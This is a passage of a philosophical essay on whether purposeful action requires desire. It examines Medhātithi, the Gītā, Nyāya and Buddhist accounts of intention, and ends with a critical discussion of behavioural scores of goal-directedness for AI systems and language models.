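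His comment on the verse in between confirms this. In that verse, Manu calls saṅkalpa the root of desire. Freschi (2021), in *Medhātithi on intention and action*, translates saṅkalpa as "intention", but Medhātithi explains it as the cognition that a certain thing produces a certain effect. A desire follows this cognition, then the resolve "I will do it", then the action. A reader who commented on Freschi's post suggested that the resolve is closer to what we call an intention, and that saṅkalpa is more like Hume's "prospect of pain or pleasure". On either reading, Medhātithi puts a desire between the cognition and the action, and he says that nobody can perform a sacrifice without a desire.

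Medhātithi also compares this desire to smoke. A man who burns wood to cook his food produces smoke whether he wants it or not. The comparison doesn't quite fit his theory, because the smoke plays no part in the cooking. If desire were like smoke, it would reliably indicate that someone was acting on a saṅkalpa but would contribute nothing to the action, much as Nagel thought of motivated desires. Medhātithi's theory requires desire to contribute something, since he counts desiring among the mental activities at the root of everything people undertake.

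Framarin accepts that the Manusmṛti requires a desire, but only a desire to do the act itself. On his reading, a man may perform the agnihotra with the purpose of fulfilling a Vedic injunction, the belief that this rite will fulfil it, and a desire to perform the rite, without desiring to fulfil the injunction. If Framarin is right, the text conflicts with the common Humean view that every desire for a means comes from a desire for an end. But the man still desires to perform the rite, so the Manusmṛti can't support the claim that Indian authors require only a goal for action.

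Framarin's reading of the Nyāya texts has a similar problem. He takes rāga and dveṣa, the defects that Gautama condemns, to be desires in the narrower sense. He thinks that a person without them can still act from a calm purpose, which Maṇḍana calls icchā. This is a reasonable account of what these authors wanted people to give up, but in Nyāya icchā is a thick desire even when it is calm. Even Prabhākara's followers, who seem most likely to support Framarin, hold that a desire to act precedes effort. The tradition gives him good evidence that people can act without first desiring the *result*, but much weaker evidence that they can act with no desire at all.

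### Reviews and more recent readings

In a 2010 review of Framarin's book, Brodbeck complained that "Indian philosophy" is too loose an object of study, and that Framarin treats commentaries as plain explanations of older texts when they are often creative works. The complaint matters more for the Manusmṛti, where so much depends on Medhātithi's commentary, than for the argument about the Gītā. Interpreters who say that the whole tradition linked action to desire are generalising too, and Framarin needs only some exceptions to answer them.

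In a 2011 review, Joydeep Bagchee called Framarin's book "lucid, persuasive, and well-executed". He also found that each chapter approaches the problem afresh, and that the consequences become clear only when one reads the earlier papers. Framarin took this as a criticism and wrote a reply. Bagchee answered that he had meant that the papers further support a book that stands on its own. He added that the Gītā is central to the book, since Framarin turns to the other texts to find out whether Indian authors generally believed that action entails desire.

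Several later writers agree that the Gītā's author didn't believe that action requires desire. Agarwala (2021), in *Desireless Action in the Bhagavadgītā*, calls the belief a "modern dogma", though the objector in the Manusmṛti already held it. A dissertation, *Freedom and desire in the Bhagavad Gītā*, finds four types of desireless action in the text and argues that the self exercises its agency by consenting.

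Lehtonen objects that Framarin's reading would turn people into automata, who act "without wanting or waiting for anything". Arjuna is supposed to follow advice, and following advice seems to involve deliberating and deciding. But an agent with a purpose and beliefs about how to achieve it can do both, for example by comparing two ways of defending a flank and choosing the better one. The objection works only if deliberation requires desire, which is the point in dispute.

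Lehtonen proposes that desireless action is an attitude to outcomes. People who have it don't expect things to turn out to their advantage, don't think they are entitled to success, and regard themselves as one link in a long chain of causes. This view is closer to Framarin's than it sounds, because people can take this attitude to an outcome while still trying to bring it about.

### Whether a goal is already a desire

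Smith would say that Framarin has only changed the vocabulary, because if Arjuna has a goal, he already has a desire. Framarin can accept that he has a desire in the thin sense. Krishna would then be telling Arjuna to pursue his ends without thick desires. This advice is substantive only if an agent who followed it would differ in some way from one who didn't.

Krishna describes some of the differences himself. *Pleasure, Desire, and Welfare in Buddhist and Hindu Texts* (Framarin and Harris 2021) translates 2.62–63, where he says that a person who dwells on attractive objects takes pleasure in them, and that this pleasure leads to desire. Desire leads to anger, presumably when something frustrates it, and anger leads to bewilderment and confusion of memory. Śaṅkara explains that the bewildered person can no longer tell right actions from wrong ones and has forgotten what scripture and his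 teachers taught him. Elsewhere in the Mahābhārata, a wise butcher says that people suffer when they are separated from what they like.

Suppose two captains have orders to hold similar bridges, and both are good at it. When the barricades give way, each pulls down a barn for timber, so both pass James's test of finding new means to a fixed end. The first captain has set his heart on winning. He thinks about victory when he should be checking the sentries, and he is furious when the enemy gets across. When ordered to withdraw, he finds reasons to stay another hour. The second captain thinks about the bridge when it needs thinking about. If he loses it, he reports the loss and asks what to do next, and if the order to withdraw comes first, he leaves at once.

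The order to withdraw is especially informative because it affects what the captains do, not only how they feel. It resembles devaluing a rat's food. The second captain might lose all interest in victory and still defend the bridge, but he stops when defending it is no longer his duty. His behaviour depends on what he thinks he has to do, much as the rat's depends on what it likes.

A goal also seems steadier than an appetite. Freschi points out that Vedic rites can go on for hours or days, too long for a passing desire to sustain them. A siege can also last too long for that. But she adds that Mīmāṃsā authors traced each rite to a basic desire for something like sons, rain or happiness, and a lasting desire of this kind needn't always be in anyone's thoughts.

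A defender of desire will say that the second captain wants to do his duty. We can test this too by imagining that the enemy captures him and he can no longer do any part of it. If he frets in his cell, he probably had a thick desire to do his duty and is not yet the same in success and failure. If he is as calm there as he was on the bridge, the defender can attribute to him only a thin desire, one that shows only in what he pursues.

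A better reply is that a lack of distress doesn't prove a lack of thick desire, since someone can want a cup of tea mildly and hardly mind when there is none. The second captain may have thick desires without being attached to them, in which case Krishna is forbidding only attachment and the usual interpretation is right. Framarin holds that desire as such characteristically involves a disposition to joy or disappointment, so even the tea drinker should be slightly disappointed. If he is right, a captain who felt nothing at all would have no desire to win. But it is doubtful that every desire comes with such feelings, and Smith denies that desires have to feel like anything.

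Arjuna's own change of mind doesn't settle the question either. At 18.73 he says that his confusion is gone, his memory has returned, and he will do as Krishna says. Krishna had earlier traced confusion and loss of memory to desire and anger, so Arjuna seems to be reporting that he sees clearly again, not that he has a new desire. However, Krishna has also given him things to want. At 2.37 he promises Arjuna heaven if he dies and the earth if he wins, and at 18.58 he says that Arjuna will overcome all difficulties if he listens and perish if he doesn't. A Humean can say that one of these promises motivated him.

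### Wanting to be liberated

Krishna's greatest promise is liberation. But if Arjuna gives up the fruits of action in order to be liberated, liberation looks like one more fruit. Some interpreters accept this and say that Krishna permits only the desire for liberation. Framarin replies that their reasons for excluding other desires would also exclude this one. For example, if desires are bad because it hurts when they are frustrated, the desire for liberation ought to be among the worst, since a seeker may fail for many lifetimes.

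Lehtonen notes that Sanskrit authors wouldn't generally have called this desire kāma. They had a separate word for it, mumukṣā. This removes the contradiction in the wording, but giving a desire its own name doesn't change its usual effects. A man who longs for liberation may still count his years of practice and despair when nothing happens.

Vātsyāyana faces a particular difficulty because he thinks liberation contains no pleasure. It is complete freedom from pain, and since pleasure and pain both require a body, they end together. An opponent asks why anyone would aim at such a state, given that people act to get what they want. Vātsyāyana answers that they also act to get rid of what they don't want, and that no pleasure comes without pain. The seeker learns to see all of embodied life as pain, loses heart for it, becomes detached from it, and finally becomes free. Vātsyāyana adds that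 a seeker attached to eternal bliss would not be liberated, because attachment is a form of bondage.

At first, this seeker clearly has a thick desire, because he has suffered and wants the suffering to stop. Uddyotakara was willing to make an exception for this kind of desire. Once the seeker is detached, pleasure no longer motivates him, and if he still hated pain he would have aversion, which Gautama counts among the defects. If he nevertheless goes on meditating, he may be pursuing an end without any thick desire.

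He might also be meditating from habit, like an overtrained rat pressing its lever. To find out, we would have to see how he responds to an obstacle. Suppose a rockfall blocks the cave where he meditates. If he sits down outside it every morning and does nothing, habit is a good explanation, but if he calmly goes to look for another cave, he is still pursuing liberation. Vātsyāyana would say that he must have a desire, because an effort to obtain something comes from one. But Nyāya authors hold that people can perceive their own desires. If the seeker examined his mind carefully and found only the knowledge that embodied life is painful and the effort of climbing the hill, the climb would be Vātsyāyana's only evidence of a desire linking the two.

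## Intention without craving in Buddhist thought

Buddhist authors use separate words for several of the things that English calls desire, and they condemn only some of them. They need the distinction to explain how the Buddha, with no craving left, could go on teaching for forty-five years, as tradition says he did. It also means that a Buddhist would not have to choose between saying that Vātsyāyana's seeker, who looks for another cave, desires liberation and saying that he desires nothing.

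### Intention, craving and the wish to act

In Aṅguttara Nikāya 6.63, the Buddha tells his monks that by action he means intention (cetanā), and explains that "having intended/willed, one acts through body, speech or mind" (quoted in Finnigan 2011, *Buddhist metaethics*). "Action" here means karma, the kind of deed that shapes a person's future lives, so a monk who treads on a beetle in the dark without meaning to has not done the deed of killing it. The Buddha doesn't say how much wanting an intention involves, and translators have taken very different views. *Freedom from responsibility* (Coseru 2016) lists eleven English renderings of cetanā, among them "drive", "effort" and "choice". A drive sounds like a desire, but Nyāya authors place effort after desire.

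Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century Theravāda commentator, is more precise. In the Visuddhimagga, he compares intention to a senior pupil who does his own lesson and gets the other pupils to do theirs. Intention organises the other mental factors around an object and is present in every moment of consciousness, even when someone is only looking at a wall. Craving (taṇhā) arises from feeling, as when a person finds something pleasant and can't let it go. Buddhaghosa likens the wish to act (chanda) to the mind stretching out a hand for its object. Both the Pali word he uses to explain chanda and cikīrṣā, Viśvanātha's term for the desire to act, come from the verb "to do".

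*Chanda*, the wish to act, is ethically neutral, since a thief and a nurse both have it. But the standard list of hindrances to meditation begins with *kāmacchanda*, *chanda* for sense pleasures, so a translator can't tell from the word *chanda* alone whether a wish is harmless.

Intention can also occur without the wish to act. According to the Abhidhammattha-saṅgaha, a medieval Theravāda manual, an awakened person sometimes smiles from a type of consciousness that includes intention and energy but no wish to act. The smile seems to be a bodily movement without even the mildest desire, but it is a weak counterexample to the thesis that goal-directed behaviour involves desire, because it needn't have a goal. The manual does list the wish to act when the same person gives a gift or teaches a pupil.

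### The walk to the park

In Saṃyutta Nikāya 51.15, the brahmin Unnābha asks the Buddha's attendant, Ānanda, what people hope to achieve by following the Buddha. Ānanda says that they aim to abandon desire (chanda). Asked how they do this, he describes four kinds of concentration, which rest on desire, energy, mind and investigation. Unnābha replies that the task will then never end, because nobody can get rid of desire by means of desire.

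Ānanda asks Unnābha whether he had a desire to come to the park, and whether it subsided when he got there. Unnābha agrees that it did, and says the same of the energy, thought and investigation that went into coming. Ānanda says that a fully awakened monk likewise once had a desire to become awakened, which subsided when he succeeded.

Unnābha seems to assume that a desire stays until something removes it, so the desire that removes all the others must itself be removed. Ānanda is right that some desires end by themselves, but craving also subsides when people get what they crave. A drunkard no longer craves the glass he has just emptied, but he craves the next one, and no glass ends his craving for good. Unnābha wanted to reach a particular park on a particular day, so nothing of that wish is left once he arrives. We would have learned more from his reaction to a locked gate. If he had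 looked for another way in and then gone home cheerfully, we would have good evidence that he wasn't clinging to his visit.

Unnābha's wish to go to the park is at least a desire in the thin sense, since it explains why he was heading there. Ānanda also treats it as a thick desire, because he lists it separately from the thought and the energy and expects Unnābha to remember it. A sceptic could say that Unnābha remembers only setting out and infers the wish from that. But if a neighbour had kept him talking at home for an hour, he would have wanted to go the whole time, before making any effort to leave, and he might have noticed his impatience. The dialogue therefore doesn't support Framarin's view that someone can have a purpose without a desire, since Ānanda relies on desire to get people to the end of craving.

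He explains how a seeker stops wanting to be awakened, but not why an awakened person continues to act. The simplest answer is that new wishes keep arising, such as to fetch water or answer a question, and each ends when the task is done. The Theravāda manual supports this, as do some texts of the Mahāyāna, the later movement whose ideal is the bodhisattva, someone who vows to become a Buddha for the sake of all beings. These Mahāyāna texts list eighteen qualities unique to a Buddha, including that his chanda never declines.

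### Wishes without an owner

If there is no self, it may seem odd to ask whose wish took Unnābha to the park. Vasubandhu, who wrote in the fourth or fifth century, explains action without a self. Chadha and Nichols (2026), in *Questioning the grounds for Buddhist Physicalism*, quote his sequence, in which recollection leads to interest, and then in turn to consideration, wilful effort, vital energy and bodily action. "So, what does the self do here?" he asks. "Interest" translates the Sanskrit chanda, and "wilful effort" translates prayatna, the Nyāya word for effort. His sequence is therefore very close to Vātsyāyana's, but it leaves out the self.

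Vasubandhu needs only causal connections within a single series of states, not Vātsyāyana's single agent. In the *Questions of King Milinda*, the monk Nāgasena compares such a series to milk that turns into curds, then butter, then ghee. The ghee isn't the same thing as the milk, but it comes from that particular milk. In the same way, Unnābha's wish comes from his own memories.

Chadha and Nichols stress that Vasubandhu judges whether something is real by whether it has effects. He argues against the Nyāya self on the grounds that there are no effects left for it to produce. Arguing that the self is unreal because it has parts wouldn't persuade Nyāya philosophers, since they think it has none. A Nyāya author could object that the sequence is incomplete, because many things come to mind and only some of them arouse interest. But adding a self doesn't explain the difference unless the self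 already has some desire, and then the desire explains it.

A more serious doubt is whether anyone can act on purpose without the thought "I", which Kumārila considered necessary. Maithani, in *How a Buddha Acts*, illustrates a related worry with a man, Suhesh, who is sitting in a park when someone screams that a hungry leopard is nearby. Suhesh believes that leopards eat humans, that Suhesh is a human and that Suhesh would hate to be eaten. It is hard to see why he would run unless he also thinks "I am Suhesh". Yet a deer runs from a leopard without thinking about who it is, because the danger only has to seem near. Chadha and Nichols point out that many animals look after their young without any idea of a self, though they allow that some students may need to think of their own future rewards to keep studying.

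Coseru objects that kindness and hatred exist only as somebody's states, just as pain exists only as the burning or stinging that a particular person feels. He may be right that a wish needs a point of view, but that point of view could belong to a connected series. To have a goal, the series must also be able to correct itself. When Unnābha takes a wrong turning, his memory of the road has to affect where he puts his feet, and Vasubandhu's account allows for this.

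### The jewel, the pillar and the wheel

Many Mahāyāna authors describe a Buddha who seems to have no wishes and make no effort. He helps countless beings without deliberating, as a wish-fulfilling jewel gives people what they ask for without thinking. The Ratnagotravibhāga, a treatise on the potential for Buddhahood in all beings, uses this comparison and several others, including one to the sun, which opens lotuses without intending to. In his Bodhicaryāvatāra, the eighth-century author Śāntideva adds the example of a pillar that a snake-charmer consecrates as a remedy for poison, and that goes on curing people after he dies. Candrakīrti, a century or so earlier, compares a Buddha's activity to a potter's wheel that keeps turning and shaping pots after the potter has stopped pushing it.

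All of these serve an end without pursuing one. The jewel would grant opposite wishes to two quarrelling neighbours, so it has no aim of its own. The pillar is like Vātsyāyana's axe, except that its user is dead. The wheel would keep turning if the clay ran out. If a Buddha is like them, he is a process that benefits others. Śāntideva traces a Buddha's appearances partly to the vow the Buddha made as a bodhisattva, so a thick desire is part of the explanation, but it is a past desire, like the charmer's wish to cure snakebite.

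Finnigan explains the philosophical reason for going so far through John Dunne's interpretation of Dharmakīrti, who identified conceptual thought with ignorance because concepts lump together momentary things that are really distinct. On this view, a Buddha has no ignorance and therefore no concepts, so he can't compare two courses of action. On Dunne's reading, Candrakīrti denies a Buddha even perception, and Dunne remarks that "one might even conclude that such a buddha is simply dead".

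Unlike the pillar, which cures whoever comes to it but doesn't look for people with snakebites, the Buddha in older accounts of his life went looking for people to teach. After his awakening, he was inclined to keep silent, and a god had to ask him three times to teach. He then looked over the world out of compassion and agreed. He thought first of two men who had once taught him, but learned that both had recently died, so he walked to Benares to find five former companions instead. This meets James's test, since he kept the end fixed and changed the means.

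### Whether a Buddha acts on intentions

Damien Keown, a scholar of Buddhist ethics, interprets intention as the faculty of moral choice. His model is the Buddha's hesitation before teaching, when the Buddha recognised that he could either teach or stay silent and decided to teach. If ethical conduct always involves recognising options and choosing between them, a Buddha without concepts isn't capable of it.

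Finnigan tries to resolve the conflict by separating intention from choice. People brush their teeth and talk to their friends intentionally, usually without weighing alternatives. She imagines a university department head who has sponsored a child for years and writes a cheque each month when she sees the date on her calendar. The department head formed the intention long ago and could still explain why she pays. Similarly, a Buddha's compassion could be a disposition to respond in certain ways, and his responses would be intentional because he had deliberately cultivated that disposition.

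The example doesn't say whether the sponsor would stop paying if she learned that the charity was stealing the money. If she would stop at once, her payments are still directed at the child's welfare. If she would carry on, she is acting from habit, like the overtrained rats, and her goal lies in the past, as the bodhisattva's vow does. So earlier cultivation isn't enough to give a Buddha a goal *now*. A better candidate is the other part of Finnigan's account, that a Buddha responds to a suffering being as a suffering being, in the right way and at the right time.

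Finnigan recognises that this is hard to reconcile with Dharmakīrti's view that we perceive only momentary particulars. She takes an example from Shoryu Katsura, in which a monk sees a woman as a skeleton, a lustful man sees her as an object of lust, and a dog sees her as a meal. Each acts according to how he sees her. Finnigan concludes that Dharmakīrti must either allow some rudimentary concepts into perception or define conceptual thought so narrowly that seeing a suffering being doesn't involve it.

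Even the narrow definition doesn't explain the Buddha's journey to Benares. In the story, he sees with his divine eye that his five companions are living there, but he still has to connect what he sees with a long walk. On the way, he must keep in mind a meeting that hasn't happened yet. A trained response to what is in front of him could explain how he helps an injured stranger, but it is harder to see how it could explain the journey.

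Finnigan (2011), in *How can a buddha come to act?*, criticised an earlier proposal by Jay Garfield about a Buddha's action. Garfield, in *Hey, Buddha! Don't think! Just act!*, accepted much of what she said but rejected her main criticism and her own account. According to Maithani, Garfield holds that ordinary people form an intention between perceiving and acting, whereas a Buddha acts directly on what he perceives, without first forming an intention. Finnigan replied that Garfield had misrepresented her argument as presupposing a mainstream Western theory of action.

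Some of Garfield's examples elsewhere make his view attractive. In *Mindfulness and Ethics*, he describes a visitor who tells a sick friend that he came to the hospital only because it was the virtuous thing to do. The visit would have been kinder if he had simply been concerned about his friend. Similarly, something has gone wrong if a pianist has to ask herself mid-performance which notes come next.

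But a pianist who doesn't ask herself this is still trying to play the sonata. She may change her fingering if a key sticks, and she stops if the hall catches fire. A Buddha could likewise act without a preceding thought and still pursue the welfare of others. If Garfield means only this by acting without intention, his Buddha has a goal. If he means that a Buddha has no cetanā, he needs to explain in what sense a Buddha acts, since the Buddha himself identified action with cetanā.

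Adam, a scholar whom Finnigan discusses, accepts that an awakened person doesn't act. He points out that the discourses describe such a person as having destroyed action, and he calls what remains good conduct or "awakened activity". In the Theravāda manual's less drastic solution, awakened people still have intentions, but these no longer produce karma. This view seems better to me, because something has to direct the walk to Benares, whatever we call it.

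Maithani attributes pro-attitudes, in Davidson's sense, to the Buddha and argues that they needn't be conceptual. One of them is care for other beings. When a Buddha sees someone injured at the side of the road, he helps, because his care matches something he can do. When he is in bed with flu, he still cares but does nothing. This makes him much less like the jewel, because he has this care whether or not he is helping anyone. The care is a good candidate for a thick desire.

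The proposal is weaker at explaining how care leads to one action and not another. For Davidson, a pro-attitude explains an action only together with a belief, and Maithani's Buddha has no beliefs. Calling bandaging the wound the appropriate action doesn't explain why the Buddha does that instead of sweeping the road. Viśvanātha would say that the Buddha cognises bandaging as a means to the injured person's recovery, but such a cognition looks conceptual. Maithani also counts mindlessly opening Facebook as acting on a pro-attitude, so his category includes habits that may not serve anything the agent cares about.

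### A Buddha without experience

*Buddhas as Zombies: A Buddhist Reduction of Subjectivity* (Siderits, 2011) takes its title from the philosophers' zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences. In *Buddhist Physicalism III*, a set of lecture slides on the same subject, Siderits describes consciousness as a posit of a useful theory. According to *Buddha in the Chinese Room* (Stoll, 2020), Siderits also holds that nothing in the Abhidharma analysis of a person prevents physical things from playing the mental roles. Buddhaghosa had already compared a person to a wooden puppet that walks and stands as if it took an interest in what it was doing.

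In the traditional story, the five companions agree not to welcome the Buddha, and he has to persuade them to listen. A zombie who persuaded them in his place would pass James's test, and a short list of reflexes wouldn't explain his behaviour. He would have a goal, and so a desire in the thin sense. He would also have a thick desire if some state in him, distinct from his information and his effort, kept him going when the five refused. A Nyāya author would look for that state by introspection, which a zombie can't provide. But if Smith is right that a desire needn't feel like anything, the zombie's lack of experience doesn't show that he lacks the desire.

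Chadha and Nichols raise a different problem in their review of a later book by Siderits, which treats conscious experience as a useful fiction. They argue that if conscious states aren't real, suffering isn't real either, and Buddhists should teach that instead of denying the self. This is a strong objection to Siderits as an interpreter of Buddhism, because his view seems to leave a Buddha with no suffering to cure. A Buddha could still have the goal of curing it, though, just as a doctor can try to cure an illness that nobody has.

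A being without feelings couldn't have craving as Buddhists understand it, because craving arises from feeling. Stoll cites Charles Goodman's suggestion that there could be a being with conceptions but no feeling-tones, the pleasant or painful side of experience. The Buddha of the early discourses has feelings but is free from craving. In one discourse, he is in severe pain after a splinter of stone injures his foot, but he bears it without distress, has his robe folded in four, and lies down on his right side.

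## Behavioural measures of goals in AI systems

If a zombie won over the five companions, an observer would have only his behaviour as evidence. Researchers often start from the same kind of evidence with trained AI systems, whose behaviour comes from optimisation on data or reward rather than from hand-written rules. Some have tried to quantify Dennett's intentional stance by measuring how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it has a goal.

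### Scoring choices against a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts with a mouse in the middle of a grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where it is before moving. A utility function scores each outcome by how good it would be, say 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it. The paper defines the mouse as directed at this utility function to the extent that we can predict its moves better than chance by assuming that it optimises the function.

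A clumsy mouse can want cheese too, so the observer shouldn't assume that it always succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of success the mouse could reach, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that would reach it. In this way they assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. For a single choice, the predicted probability of an option *d* is then

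*q*(*d*) = exp(β*U*(*d*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*d*′)),

where *U* is the utility function and the sum runs over all the options. The number β represents how reliably the mouse takes the better option. If β is 0 it moves at random, and the larger β is, the more often it goes to the cheese. The observer picks the β that best fits what the mouse did, and works out

score = average of [ln *q*(*d*) − ln(1/*n*)]

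over the choices the mouse actually made, where *n* is the number of options. The first term reflects how well the goal predicts these choices, and the second how well blind guessing does. The result is in nats, which are units of information like bits but based on natural logarithms.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best fit makes *q* equal to 0.9 for the better option, so exp(β) is 9 and β is about 2.2. The average of ln *q* is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The score is the difference, 0.37 nats. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always succeeds scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

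The score measures evidence for a goal. If a mouse makes nine moves towards the cheese and one away, that sequence is about 40 times as probable under the best-fitting version of the goal as under random movement. A longer series of choices allows a higher score because it gives the observer more chances to see the goal affect behaviour.

An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can search through many utility functions and keep the one with the highest score, but the search needs limits. If the system's own actions can count as its goal, a system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score, because we can always say that it wanted to do exactly what it did. This is desire in the thin sense, and it is just as uninformative here. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. They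 avoid the problem by choosing goals that concern something other than the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up.

### Beliefs, stakes and means

A mouse that runs away from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such behaviour is no more likely to be an accident than running towards the cheese equally often. They suggest that anyone who objects could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

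The minus sign is misleading when the system is mistaken. Suppose a signpost at a fork sends thirsty travellers left to a dry well, although there is water on the right, and 90% of them go left. With the minus sign, they score −0.37 for reaching water, as if they were trying to avoid it. The formula uses the actual result of each choice, whereas people act on the result they expect, as Nyāya philosophers insist. An observer could correct this by using the travellers' beliefs in the calculation instead of the facts, but he would have to infer those beliefs, like the goals, from their behaviour. A traveller who trusts the signpost and wants water takes the same path as one who thinks it points the wrong way and wants to avoid water. A better formula can therefore allow for mistaken beliefs once they are known, but the observer cannot identify them from the walk alone. He needs to see the travellers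 do something else, such as accept or refuse a drink.

The formula also implies that the worse a mistake is, the less often a system makes it. Suppose a system makes two choices, one between outcomes worth 1 and 0 and the other between outcomes worth 100 and 0, and gets each right 90% of the time. Scored separately, the two choices would total 0.74. But a single β has to fit both, and the larger choice practically fixes it at about 0.022. With β that small, the observer expects the system to do hardly better than chance on the smaller choice. That choice adds almost nothing to the score, so the total is only about 0.38. In this example, the measure understates the goal-directedness of a system that is equally accurate on both choices by about half.

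This may help to explain a result from an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues. The agent moved through a simulated grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the way, and a wind that sometimes blew it towards the cliff. An agent following the best possible policy scored 37.8 for pursuing the reward, while one that moved at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4. Under the formula, an observer would not expect a mistake as serious as a random step beside a cliff.

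Another result concerns means and ends. Suppose the woman on her way to the well can affect whether she drinks only by affecting whether she gets there. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, if we allow every utility function over each outcome, the score for getting there is at least as high as the score for drinking. They consider this an advantage because an observer can find evidence of a distant goal in a system's behaviour towards nearer ones. But it also means the score can't distinguish what Viśvanātha calls the desire for a result from the desire for its means. To separate the two, an observer has to bring her a jug of water and see whether she still goes to the well.

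### The magnet and the axe

An iron filing scores as high as the perfect mouse on this measure if its options are to move towards a magnet or away from it, because it always moves towards the magnet. The table adds the filing's results when James's card is in the way and the options are to press against the card or go round it. It also gives scores for an axe whose user wants half his logs split and half only notched, and gets the result he wants nine times in ten.

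| Case | What counts as success | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Filing, no card | Reaching the magnet | 0.69 |
| Filing, card in one trial out of ten | Reaching the magnet | 0.37 |
| Filing, card in half the trials | Reaching the magnet | 0 |
| Filing, card in every trial | Reaching the magnet | 0.69, or −0.69 with the minus sign |
| Axe | Splitting the log | 0 |
| Axe | Doing to the log what the user wants | 0.37 |

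The filing behaves the same way throughout, and its score changes only because the experimenter uses the card more or less often. An average over trials can't replace James's test, in which one well-chosen obstacle is stronger evidence than any number of easy successes. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on the situations in which they observe a system. They suggest that intervening, as Zachary Kenton and colleagues do in an earlier test, might distinguish true goals from spurious ones. The earlier test defines an agent as a system that adapts when the workings of its environment change. It gives only a yes or no, and the answer depends on which variables the modeller labels as "mechanisms". Still, it is a behavioural test, so the filing's high score is no reason to give up on behaviour as evidence.

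One could give a filing a score of ln 1, which is 0, on the grounds that it has only one option. The same reasoning would exclude many trained AI systems, because a computer program without randomness also does only one thing in a given state.

The axe raises a different difficulty. It seems to have no goal if we leave out what the woodcutter wants, but if we include his wishes, it appears to follow them fairly reliably. MacDermott and colleagues say that we can fully measure the goal-directedness of systems that take instructions only if the instruction is part of the target. A language model that carries out nine requests in ten will then get the same score as the axe. Obstacles partly distinguish the two, since an AI agent whose first command fails may try another, while an axe with a broken handle does nothing. But the second attempt does not show whether the agent is pursuing its own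 end or only its user's, and adjusting the formula will not settle that question.

### Having an ability and using it

A low score may also mean only that a system is incompetent. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want the cheese as much as any other and still go the wrong way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate having an ability from using it. They define goal-directedness as

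(actual result − random result) / (best result the system's abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Random choices give towers averaging 15 cm, and the model would average 17 cm if it made full use of its abilities. If it actually averages 16 cm, it scores 0.5, because its result is halfway between the two. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

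Everitt and colleagues tested each ability alone to estimate the best possible result. In the tower task, the model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading was slightly wrong. They asked the model to find the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and used them to simulate how well it would choose if it always measured that carefully. In other tasks, the model had to divide three to five blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes it also had to build them, while the program occasionally replaced its move with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

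Eight language models were tested in the spring of 2025, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, although even they seemed to fall a little short on the measuring tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers, so their scores were lower. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks and largely agreed with the results of a persistence test, in which a tower of 15 blocks fell down and the model could either rebuild it or give up.

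Language models can become less accurate in long conversations, which might have explained these results. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when given the whole task at once, so length alone doesn't explain the drop in performance.

The method improves on a bare success rate because it separates a model's abilities from its use of them, much as Viśvanātha separates what is in a person's power from what she wants. But it infers those abilities only from the model's behaviour. A model that made a half-hearted effort at everything would score 1, because it would seem to be making full use of modest abilities. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has to assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. Strictly, the score compares a model's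 effort on a large task with its effort on small ones.

We also can't tell from a low score why the model held back. Its developers may have trained it to be brief or to finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Ruth's thoughts of cancelling don't show that she cares little about her tooth. Likewise, a model that stops measuring may have a second goal rather than a weak commitment to the first. Everitt and colleagues measure only the goal they give in the prompt.

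They also varied the prompt, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Its towers were somewhat better with the first prompt and worse with the second. This looks like outcome devaluation, since the model works less hard once the result is worth less, but rats in devaluation experiments aren't told to try less hard. The model may simply have treated the second prompt as another instruction, in which case it was following instructions as closely as before.

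### Whether any score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They describe a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Since no move brings the mouse closer to cheese, they say, we can't tell random wandering from the best possible search. They add that the definition they examine therefore makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. In one variation, they replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move. In another, they replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

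MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect, which covers the mouse without cheese and the stone. The formula also gives 0 for the black hole, because when both directions are equally good, every β predicts an even chance of each. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that if 0 is the only possible score, it is also the highest, so all behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese. This is a strange reading, because 0 is also the score for moving at random. But they are right that 0 doesn't prove the absence of a goal. A hungry mouse may search an empty grid from corner to corner and still score 0, so an experimenter should test for its goal with cheese in the grid. MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

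The method of Everitt and colleagues gives no answer for the stone and the black hole, although Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that it could help with them, since it takes limited abilities into account. In both cases the best result and the random result are the same, so the formula requires dividing 0 by 0.

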